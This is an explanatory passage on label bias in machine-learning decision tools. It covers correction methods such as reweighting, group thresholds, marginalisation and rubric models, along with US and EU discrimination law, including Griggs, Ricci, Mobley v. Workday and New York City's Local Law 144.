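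The formula explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and equally reliable ratings, the FPR would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

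A difference in base rates may come from biased labels. If the firm treats its managers' past decisions as the correct labels, a model that copies those decisions exactly will pass every test of calibration and equal opportunity, because these tests compare predictions with the labels. Demographic parity and the swap test don't use labels, so they avoid this problem. The swap test is also the closest of the four to the firm's rule that nobody should lose points for being a woman, but a model can pass it and still disadvantage women through cues that the test leaves unchanged.

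Meeting a fairness criterion doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. The firm could reach demographic parity by interviewing only 25 As, which would help no B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to make decisions fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

### Saying how the labels went wrong

Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 applicants in each group are suited. The managers judged every A correctly but rejected 20 of the 50 suited Bs, regardless of what else was in their files. The records therefore show 50 suited As and 30 suited Bs. They would show the same totals if the managers had been fair and only 30 Bs had been suited, so the firm needs either outside evidence, such as an audit of its managers, or an assumption about which case is true.

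In *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), developers write such assumptions as explicit rules. For a yes-or-no label, the rules need two probabilities for each of the two groups: the chance that a manager rejects a suited applicant and the chance that he accepts an unsuited one. In the example, the chance of rejecting a suited B is 40% and the other three probabilities are zero. During training, the model predicts who is suited, the rules turn that into a prediction of what the managers would have recorded, and the computer adjusts the model until the predicted records match the real ones. The developer can then discard the rules and use the model's predictions of who is suited.

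The developer has to get the probabilities from a source other than the biased labels, because learning them together with the model from those labels alone has no unique best answer. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem in separating people's wants from their errors. In simulations, small mistakes in the probabilities did little harm.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) makes the more general assumption that decision-makers try to be accurate, so their labels stay as close to the truth as their bias allows. For demographic parity, this means bias multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for every member of a group. Bias would then affect borderline Bs most and have no effect on a B who was certain to be suited. The managers in the example don't behave like that, and real employers may not either.

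Jiang and Nachum also assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen criterion. With demographic parity, this means assuming that the true rate of positive labels is the same in every group. If it isn't, the method will correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

### Changing the weights, the labels or the cut-off

*Reweighting* leaves the records as they are but makes some count more in training. The 100 Bs in the example have 30 favourable labels and 70 unfavourable ones. If each favourable label for a B gets a weight of 70/30, or about 2.33, the favourable and unfavourable labels have equal total weight, as they do for As.

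To see the effect, take a B whose file implies a chance *q* of being suited. The managers accepted only 60% of suited Bs, so the chance of a favourable label is 0.6*q*. Suppose the model selects anyone whose predicted chance is above 50%. Without reweighting, a B needs 0.6*q* to exceed 0.5, which means a true chance above 83%. With reweighting, the two labels balance when

2.33 × 0.6*q* = 1 − 0.6*q*,

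which gives *q* = 50%, the same bar that As face. The correction is exact here because half the applicants are suited. The scores themselves remain slightly wrong, and a B with a true chance of 80% would get a score of 68%.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, training with an equal opportunity constraint also recovers the best model from labels biased in this way. Equalised odds can fail to do so. A model that selected exactly the suited applicants would choose every B with a favourable label, so it would satisfy equal opportunity on the biased records. But it would also choose 20 of the 70 Bs with unfavourable labels and none of the corresponding As. Equalised odds would rule out this ideal model, because the managers' 20 mistakes would count as the model's false positives. The paper finds demographic parity inadequate too.

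Jiang and Nachum's algorithm finds the weights by training a model repeatedly and adjusting a number λ, which starts at zero. If the model selects a group less often than average, the algorithm raises λ and retrains with a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) on the group's favourable labels and 1/(1 + e^λ) on its unfavourable ones. A λ of 0.85 gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the ratio needed in the example.

On five standard datasets and four fairness criteria, this method came closest to meeting the criterion in 15 of 20 comparisons. A test with handwritten digits is more informative, because the true labels were known. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". An uncorrected model then identified 88.2% of new images correctly, compared with 96.2% after reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. However, they gave the algorithm the true proportion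 of 2s, and an employer rarely knows the true proportion of suited applicants.

A developer can also change the labels. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed *massaging*, which ranks people with a model, then changes some of the disadvantaged group's unfavourable labels to favourable and does the reverse for the other group. Jiang and Nachum prefer reweighting partly because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

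*Group-specific thresholds* correct the decisions after training. In the example, the firm could select As with a predicted chance above 50% and Bs with one above 30%, since 0.6 × 50% = 30%. This takes little work and, if the 40% rejection rate is right, holds both groups to the same true bar. But the firm has to know each applicant's group when it decides and openly apply different cut-offs, which may be unlawful.

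### Taking out the group signal

*Orthogonalisation* transforms the features so that they carry no information about group membership. Isley and colleagues prove that any selection based on such features gives each group the same share of places as its share of applicants. If women make up 40% of applicants but deserve 55% of the places because they are stronger on average, they will still get 40%, because the method removes the evidence that they are stronger along with the evidence that they are women. In practice it may remove only part of the group information, but Isley and colleagues still left it out of their comparison because of its drawbacks.

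Redaction is less drastic, but a model could still often infer gender from the master's applications after the researchers had neutralised the obvious cues.

In *marginalisation*, the developer leaves the model alone and averages its scores for a male and a female version of the same application:

score = *w* × (score of male version) + (1 − *w*) × (score of female version),

where *w* is a fixed weight. Both versions lead to the same average, so the method passes the swap test by construction.

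Marginalisation did some harm in the admissions experiment. Even with undistorted labels, the model had favoured women by 0.67 points, apparently because of omitted-variable bias. With equal weights, marginalisation takes about a third of a point from a typical woman and gives a third of a point to a typical man. When the researchers added bias against women to the labels, marginalisation removed the effect of that bias on the explicit cues, but it also removed the compensation for the missing information, which left women with a penalty that no admissions officer had intended.

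### Building a model from stated criteria

Isley and colleagues' own remedy was to replace the text embeddings with their 396 measures, a rubric they developed with admissions staff to capture what the staff were looking for. Most of the measures (335) concern academic performance, and they range from a calculus grade to how strongly a referee endorses the applicant. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored every application on each measure, and the researchers trained a model to predict the distorted admissions scores from these numbers alone.

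They compared the rubric model with marginalisation and with models trained on the full text embeddings, on embeddings of redacted text, and on the embeddings and rubric together. Each model again admitted the top 20% of applicants. At every level of injected bias, the rubric model admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. Marginalisation generally did better than the other alternatives, but its class had substantially fewer women and was much less academically prepared than the rubric model's.

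The rubric works because it gives the model little information on which to base the bias. Swapping names and pronouns hardly changes a calculus grade or an employment record, and the rubric model showed virtually no bias in the swap test. The rubric also reduces omitted-variable bias.

The experiment favoured the rubric in one respect, because staff from the programme helped write it and the researchers treated the programme's scores as the truth. One would therefore expect the rubric to predict those scores well. The rubric model's classes also had the best grades, but the model used grades as inputs.

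### When more inputs make a model worse

The model trained on both the rubric and the embeddings chose worse classes than the rubric model, even though it had more inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains how this can happen. An extra input helps a model predict its label, but if the label is biased, the input can also make the model's predictions of the truth less accurate.

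Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and that people's offending tends to move halfway back to an average of eight offences. Two men, one from each neighbourhood, have three past arrests each. The first has probably committed about six offences and the second about twelve. The first will therefore commit about seven more, leading to 3.5 arrests on average, and the second about ten, leading to 2.5. A model given their neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, but anyone who reads its prediction as a measure of future crime will wrongly expect him to commit more offences. Without the neighbourhoods, the model would give both men the same score, which is a smaller error than ranking them in the wrong order.

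Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models that are linear in the extra input. The developer should leave that input out if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it rises with the proxy label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. In the admissions experiment, once the model has the rubric, the remaining signs of gender help to predict the distorted scores but have little connection with the original ones, and an input with no such connection can only add error.

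They found the same pattern in a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' health data. One model predicted medical costs from 150 inputs. Another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the second model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

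Removing inputs can make a model worse. If the errors in the labels are random, extra information generally helps. Even with biased labels, whether to remove an input can depend on facts that the data don't contain. Using 25,918 felony arrests and simulated future crimes, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a model did better without the location of the arrest if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and record. If those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again, the model did better with the location, but the arrest records can't show which is true.

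### What a rubric leaves uncorrected

A rubric limits what a model can consider, but the model still learns from biased labels how much each criterion should count. Suppose that 60% of women and 20% of men have worked in public service, that there are equal numbers of each, and that such work deserves 1 point. The managers give that point but take 2 points off every woman's score. Women make up 75% of applicants with public service and 33% of those without, so the average recorded difference between the two is

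1 − 2 × (0.75 − 0.33) ≈ 0.17.

A model whose only input is public service will give it 0.17 points. The model will pass any swap test because gender is not an input, but women will lose most of the credit for public service, which they do more often than men.

One repair is to include gender during training and then score everyone as if they had the same gender. Training would assign the 2-point penalty to gender, and public service would keep its full point. Economists have explored this form of marginalisation, and it works better here than with text embeddings because no relevant variable is missing. It would fail if the managers' bias involved public service itself, for instance if they valued such work less when a woman had done it.

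In the admissions experiment, distorted weights seem to have done little damage, since the share of women the rubric model admitted stayed stable even under heavy bias. But that artificial bias was the same, on average, for every woman. Real officers might discount women's mathematics grades or read the same praise differently in a woman's letter. A rubric would include those grades and letters as legitimate criteria, so the model would learn the officers' discount from the labels. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects better against disparate treatment than against disparate impact.

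### Checking against better labels

Accuracy on the old records is a poor test of a correction. In the example with 20 wrongly rejected Bs, a model that copied the managers would agree with all 200 records, while one that judged every applicant correctly would agree with only 180 and score 90%. A developer who chose the model with the higher score would keep the bias.

The same thing happened in the admissions experiment. The embedding model and the model with every input both had smaller errors than the rubric model when measured against the distorted scores, but the rubric model was the most accurate when measured against the original scores.

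A measured loss of accuracy can also mean that the predictions got worse. When Jiang and Nachum required demographic parity in predictions of which communities had high crime, the error rate rose from 12% to 30%. Without better labels, nobody can tell how much of that increase came from biased records and how much from wrong predictions.

Adriaensen and colleagues had a dataset of 856 students with both kinds of label. It recorded whether each student had passed an exam. Other researchers had primed people in a way that produced a bias against male students, then asked them to guess the results from the students' details. Trained on the guesses, Adriaensen and colleagues' method predicted the real results better than the other corrections they tried. When they scored the methods against the guesses instead, the other corrections wrongly appeared better. Their method did have an advantage,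 because it used information about how often the guesses were biased.

An employer could pay for that knowledge by having a careful panel rejudge a random sample of old applications with the names covered. If half the Bs are suited, reviewing 200 of them would yield about 100 suited Bs, enough to estimate a wrongful rejection rate of 40% to within about 10 percentage points. With three reviewers each spending half an hour on every file, that would take 300 hours. Relabelling 5,000 files would take 7,500. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting true labels for a small subset when a full set would cost too much, because even a sample too small for training can show which inputs help.

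More records from the same managers would be cheaper but much less useful. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added different faults to the training data for seven datasets and tested the models on data without those faults. Underrepresentation of a disadvantaged group did less harm than commonly believed, while biased labels combined with proxy features could do far more. An employer that responds to a biased model by collecting more women's applications, scored by the same managers, may therefore be fixing the smaller problem.

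Labels based on job performance would be better still, but to get them the firm would have to hire some people it would otherwise have rejected. A panel's second opinion costs less, but it helps only if the panel is less biased than the managers. The firm could test this with a correspondence audit, giving the panel some files with the names left visible.

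## What does discrimination law require of automated decision tools?

A firm that corrects its model toward its own rule must also comply with discrimination law. American employment law prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the two prohibitions can conflict. Disparate-impact liability matters most for a model trained on past decisions, because it doesn't require intent to discriminate and the firm may not know what the model has learned.

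### From Griggs to a three-step test

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants only in the lowest-paid department. It dropped that policy when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, took effect. It then began to require new employees who wanted jobs in the better departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the new rules continued to do their jobs well without diplomas. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the requirements were unlawful, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

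In 1991 Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

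Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step in 1978. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a screening test. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70, which is below 0.80.

Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is even lower, at 0.67, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If a large employer tests 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 60% of the men and 57% of the women, the ratio is 0.95, but chance almost certainly didn't cause the gap.

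These rules apply only where a statute creates them. The Constitution forbids governments to discriminate on purpose, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a disparity alone doesn't violate it. A defendant who thinks a bail tool treats his group unfairly therefore has less law to rely on than a job applicant does.

### Is an accurate copy of a biased decision a business necessity?

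Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that employers could often justify a biased model at the second step. Courts accept a practice that predicts job performance, and machine learning finds whatever predicts the label. If the label seems to measure job performance, the employer can point to the model's accuracy, even though its patterns may reflect past prejudice or faulty data.

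The managers who rejected 20 of 50 suited applicants from group B judged everyone in group A correctly. A model that copies them exactly selects 50 As and 30 Bs, a ratio of 0.60, so it fails the four-fifths rule. At the second step, the employer can truthfully say that the model agrees with experienced managers every time and that everyone it selects does the job well. The managers' mistakes all concern people the employer never hired, so its performance records would contain no evidence of them.

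Applicants can respond with an older case, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), in which a paper company defended its tests by showing that scores were related to supervisors' rankings of its employees. The Supreme Court found this evidence inadequate because the supervisors had used a vague standard and nobody could tell what they had considered. It also objected that the study covered experienced white workers, while the people taking the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. In machine learning terms, the company had a poor proxy label and unrepresentative data.

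Barocas and Selbst's warning therefore applies most strongly to models that predict something measurable, such as sales or how long employees stay. An employer whose model predicts only its managers' hiring decisions has a weaker defence, since it would be using the managers' decisions to justify those same decisions. At the third step, an applicant could also propose retraining the model on the judgments of a panel that hadn't seen applicants' names. But she would have to show that this would work, probably with data that only the employer holds.

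### Ricci and group-conscious correction

An employer that finds a disparity can't simply adjust the results until the groups have equal pass rates. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave examinations for promotion in its fire department. On the lieutenants' examination, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate. The ten highest scorers, who were in line for immediate promotion, were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had hoped for promotion sued.

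In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters, holding that the city's decision to discard the examination results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could have justified that decision only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A low ratio of pass rates wasn't enough, because the city would have been liable only if the examinations were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

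The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Software developers can usually make their corrections at that stage. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* also leaves employers free to revise a model for future applicants after an audit finds bias. Future applicants haven't relied on any particular version of a model, whereas people in New Haven had studied for months for an examination whose results the city then cancelled.

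The correction methods differ in how exposed they are to this objection:

- Group-specific thresholds are the riskiest. A provision that Congress added in 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores, or to adjust scores, by race or sex on employment-related tests. A firm that selected As with a predicted chance above 50% and Bs with one above 30% would have trouble explaining why this didn't apply, even if the lower number only undid its managers' bias.
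- Reweighting uses group membership during training, but the finished model can apply one formula to everyone. Its legal position is less certain, because the developer still chose the weights with race or sex in mind.
- A rubric, or new labels from a panel that can't see names, is easier to defend. Neither requires the employer to score anyone by group.

Courts must also hold firms to the same standard when the plaintiff belongs to a majority group. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that had required such plaintiffs to produce extra evidence.

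### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and that every employer turned him down. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that its tools learned from biased data, and that one tool could detect when an employer was reluctant to hire members of a protected group and recommend fewer of those candidates. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' products.

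According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. That July, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the amended complaint proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Workday had argued that the federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination didn't cover a software vendor. Lin pointed out that these laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. She held that a company can become an agent when employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that it doesn't matter whether a person or a program rejects them.

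Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the hiring decision. She also imagined a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they wouldn't be discriminating intentionally, and without the agent theory it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

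At this stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Mobley's evidence of a disparity was mostly his own record, including a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that a program rejected him, but a hundred rejections of one man can't show how applicants of other races or ages fared. The claim only had to be plausible, and Lin found that it was. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. A company can therefore know that its tool disadvantages a group, keep selling it, and be liable only for disparate impact.

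Mobley next asked the court to let others join the age claim, and four more applicants over 40 supported the request. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin granted the request in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), replying that the applicants all shared one question, whether the recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. The standard of proof was low, and the order's only direct effect was to let Mobley notify other applicants.

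Several rulings followed in 2026:

- In March, HR Dive reports, Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination lets job applicants, and not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims. Federal appeals courts in two other regions have held the opposite. According to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), the court later refused to let Workday appeal on this question before the case ends.
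- On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law, even for applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that this makes Workday directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools screen out people with disabilities through proxy features such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the court hadn't given permission to add it.

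In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class of applicants (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the brief, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. If that is right, the features could have different biases, and a single finding about bias might not apply to every applicant. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Lin plans to hold a hearing on the class in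 March 2027.

Workday denies that its tools discriminate. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a spokesperson says customers control their own hiring and the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The company also says it rigorously tests its products for bias. A model can infer race or age from qualifications, so ignoring protected traits doesn't rebut the claim about proxy features. Mobley's résumé included a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year, 1995. Workday's test results would be better evidence, but the plaintiffs have had to fight for its internal data. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes a ruling ordering Workday to hand over some documents relevant to what it knew about possible disparities.

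As of late November 2026, no court had ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Other cases may not settle the general question soon either, because an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether it used AI. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy discuss two recent examples in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (2026).

### New York City's audits

Courts examine a tool after someone sues, but New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit within the year before an employer or employment agency uses an automated tool to hire or promote people. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

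The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 330 of the men and 170 of the women score above the median. The rates are 55% and 42.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.77.

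The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't cover age, so its audits wouldn't test the age discrimination claim against Workday, which 15,000 people have joined.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates under New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with poor impact ratios also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

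New York City's enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day for each violation, but that deters few employers if the city rarely finds violations. In an audit of the city's enforcement published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where city officials had found one.

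### What an impact ratio can't show

Label bias would remain largely hidden even with perfect compliance. Suppose three firms each consider 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and each has a model that copies its managers exactly. All the managers judge applicants from A correctly and never accept an unsuited applicant from B.

| | Suited As | Suited Bs | As selected | Bs selected | Impact ratio | Suited Bs wrongly rejected |
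|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Firm 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 15 |
| Firm 3 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 15 |

Firms 1 and 2 would publish the same ratio, although only Firm 2's managers were biased. Firm 3 would have a perfect ratio, although its managers rejected as many suited Bs as Firm 2's did. An auditor who saw only the selection rates couldn't tell which firms had biased labels.

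Real employers can also pass the four-fifths rule while discriminating. Kline and colleagues found discrimination in their experiment, but the contact rates for Black and white names give a ratio of 0.92, which is above four-fifths.

Local Law 144 sometimes lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which can hide further disparities. If one firm selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women and another does the reverse, each has an impact ratio of 0.67, but their pooled ratio is 1. This could realistically happen, since Kline and colleagues found that some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

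### The federal government steps back

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate-impact theory. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley in court, citing its own guidance on disparate impact in hiring algorithms, but it later deleted that guidance. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

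An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. Jerry Maatman, a lawyer who advises employers, notes in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that private plaintiffs are using the disparate-impact theory against Workday after the order directed federal agencies away from it. But applicants who have to sue on their own lose an agency that could investigate for free, and most will never learn that software screened them.

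The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its main rule against credit discrimination. Disparate treatment remains unlawful. Lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, and saying that their score was too low isn't specific enough. A rejected applicant may learn that her debts counted against her, but not whether they counted more heavily than they would have for someone else.

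### States that disagree

Some states have moved in the other direction. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated employment decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

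In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. The legislature postponed its effective date in 2025. In December 2025 Trump criticised the law in another executive order, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. Texas instead prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and its law provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

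The claim about false results assumes that the uncorrected results are true. That would be right for Firm 1, whose model accurately finds fewer suited Bs. For Firms 2 and 3, a correction would make the model more accurate. Whether the claim holds depends on what is wrong with the labels, which can't be determined from the model's results.

### European duties about data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with training data more directly. It classifies many systems for hiring, admissions and credit scoring as high-risk. Their developers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, representative enough for its purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need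 it to find and correct bias.

A developer that followed the EU AI Act's rules carefully would have to ask where its labels came from, which a New York audit doesn't require. But if the label is a manager's opinion of an applicant, the Act has no rule for deciding whether that opinion is an error. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

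Separate European laws prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, so the postponement doesn't permit a European firm to use a discriminatory model. An employer can justify a practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

### Should a disparity be enough to require an explanation?

Supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that intent is hard to prove and often absent. Even if the managers at Duke Power had sincerely believed that a diploma made a better worker, Black applicants would have lost the same jobs. Employers can also hide their motives or be unaware of their own bias. Making an employer explain a large disparity gives it a reason to check whether its requirements are useful. This argument is especially strong for a trained model, which can reproduce discrimination without anyone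 at the firm intending it.

Opponents of disparate-impact rules reply that groups can differ in schooling or experience for reasons an employer didn't cause. If every large gap can lead to an expensive lawsuit, they argue, cautious employers will hire to even out the numbers, and will then be treating people differently because of race. New Haven did something close to this in the events that led to *Ricci*. In his concurrence in that case, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact rules were compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

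Supporters of disparate-impact liability answer that an employer doesn't need to hire equal numbers from each group, since it can defend a practice by showing that it is necessary, unless someone identifies a less discriminatory alternative. That is true of the law as written, but a small firm may not be able to afford the studies needed to prove necessity. Opponents would prohibit only intentional discrimination, but then a vendor that knew its tool disadvantaged older applicants, and had not designed it to do so, would have little legal reason to fix it.

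Some of this disagreement is about evidence, and better audits could narrow it. If a disparity matters only as a sign of hidden unequal treatment, an employer that can rule out such treatment should not have to justify the disparity further. But many supporters also object to unnecessary barriers that mainly affect one group, even when the employer applies them to everyone. The firm that takes 6 points off for a career gap lowers women's scores by 1.2 points more than men's on average. Some people would say the firm treats men and women equally, while others would say it must show that career gaps affect job performance before deducting points for them.
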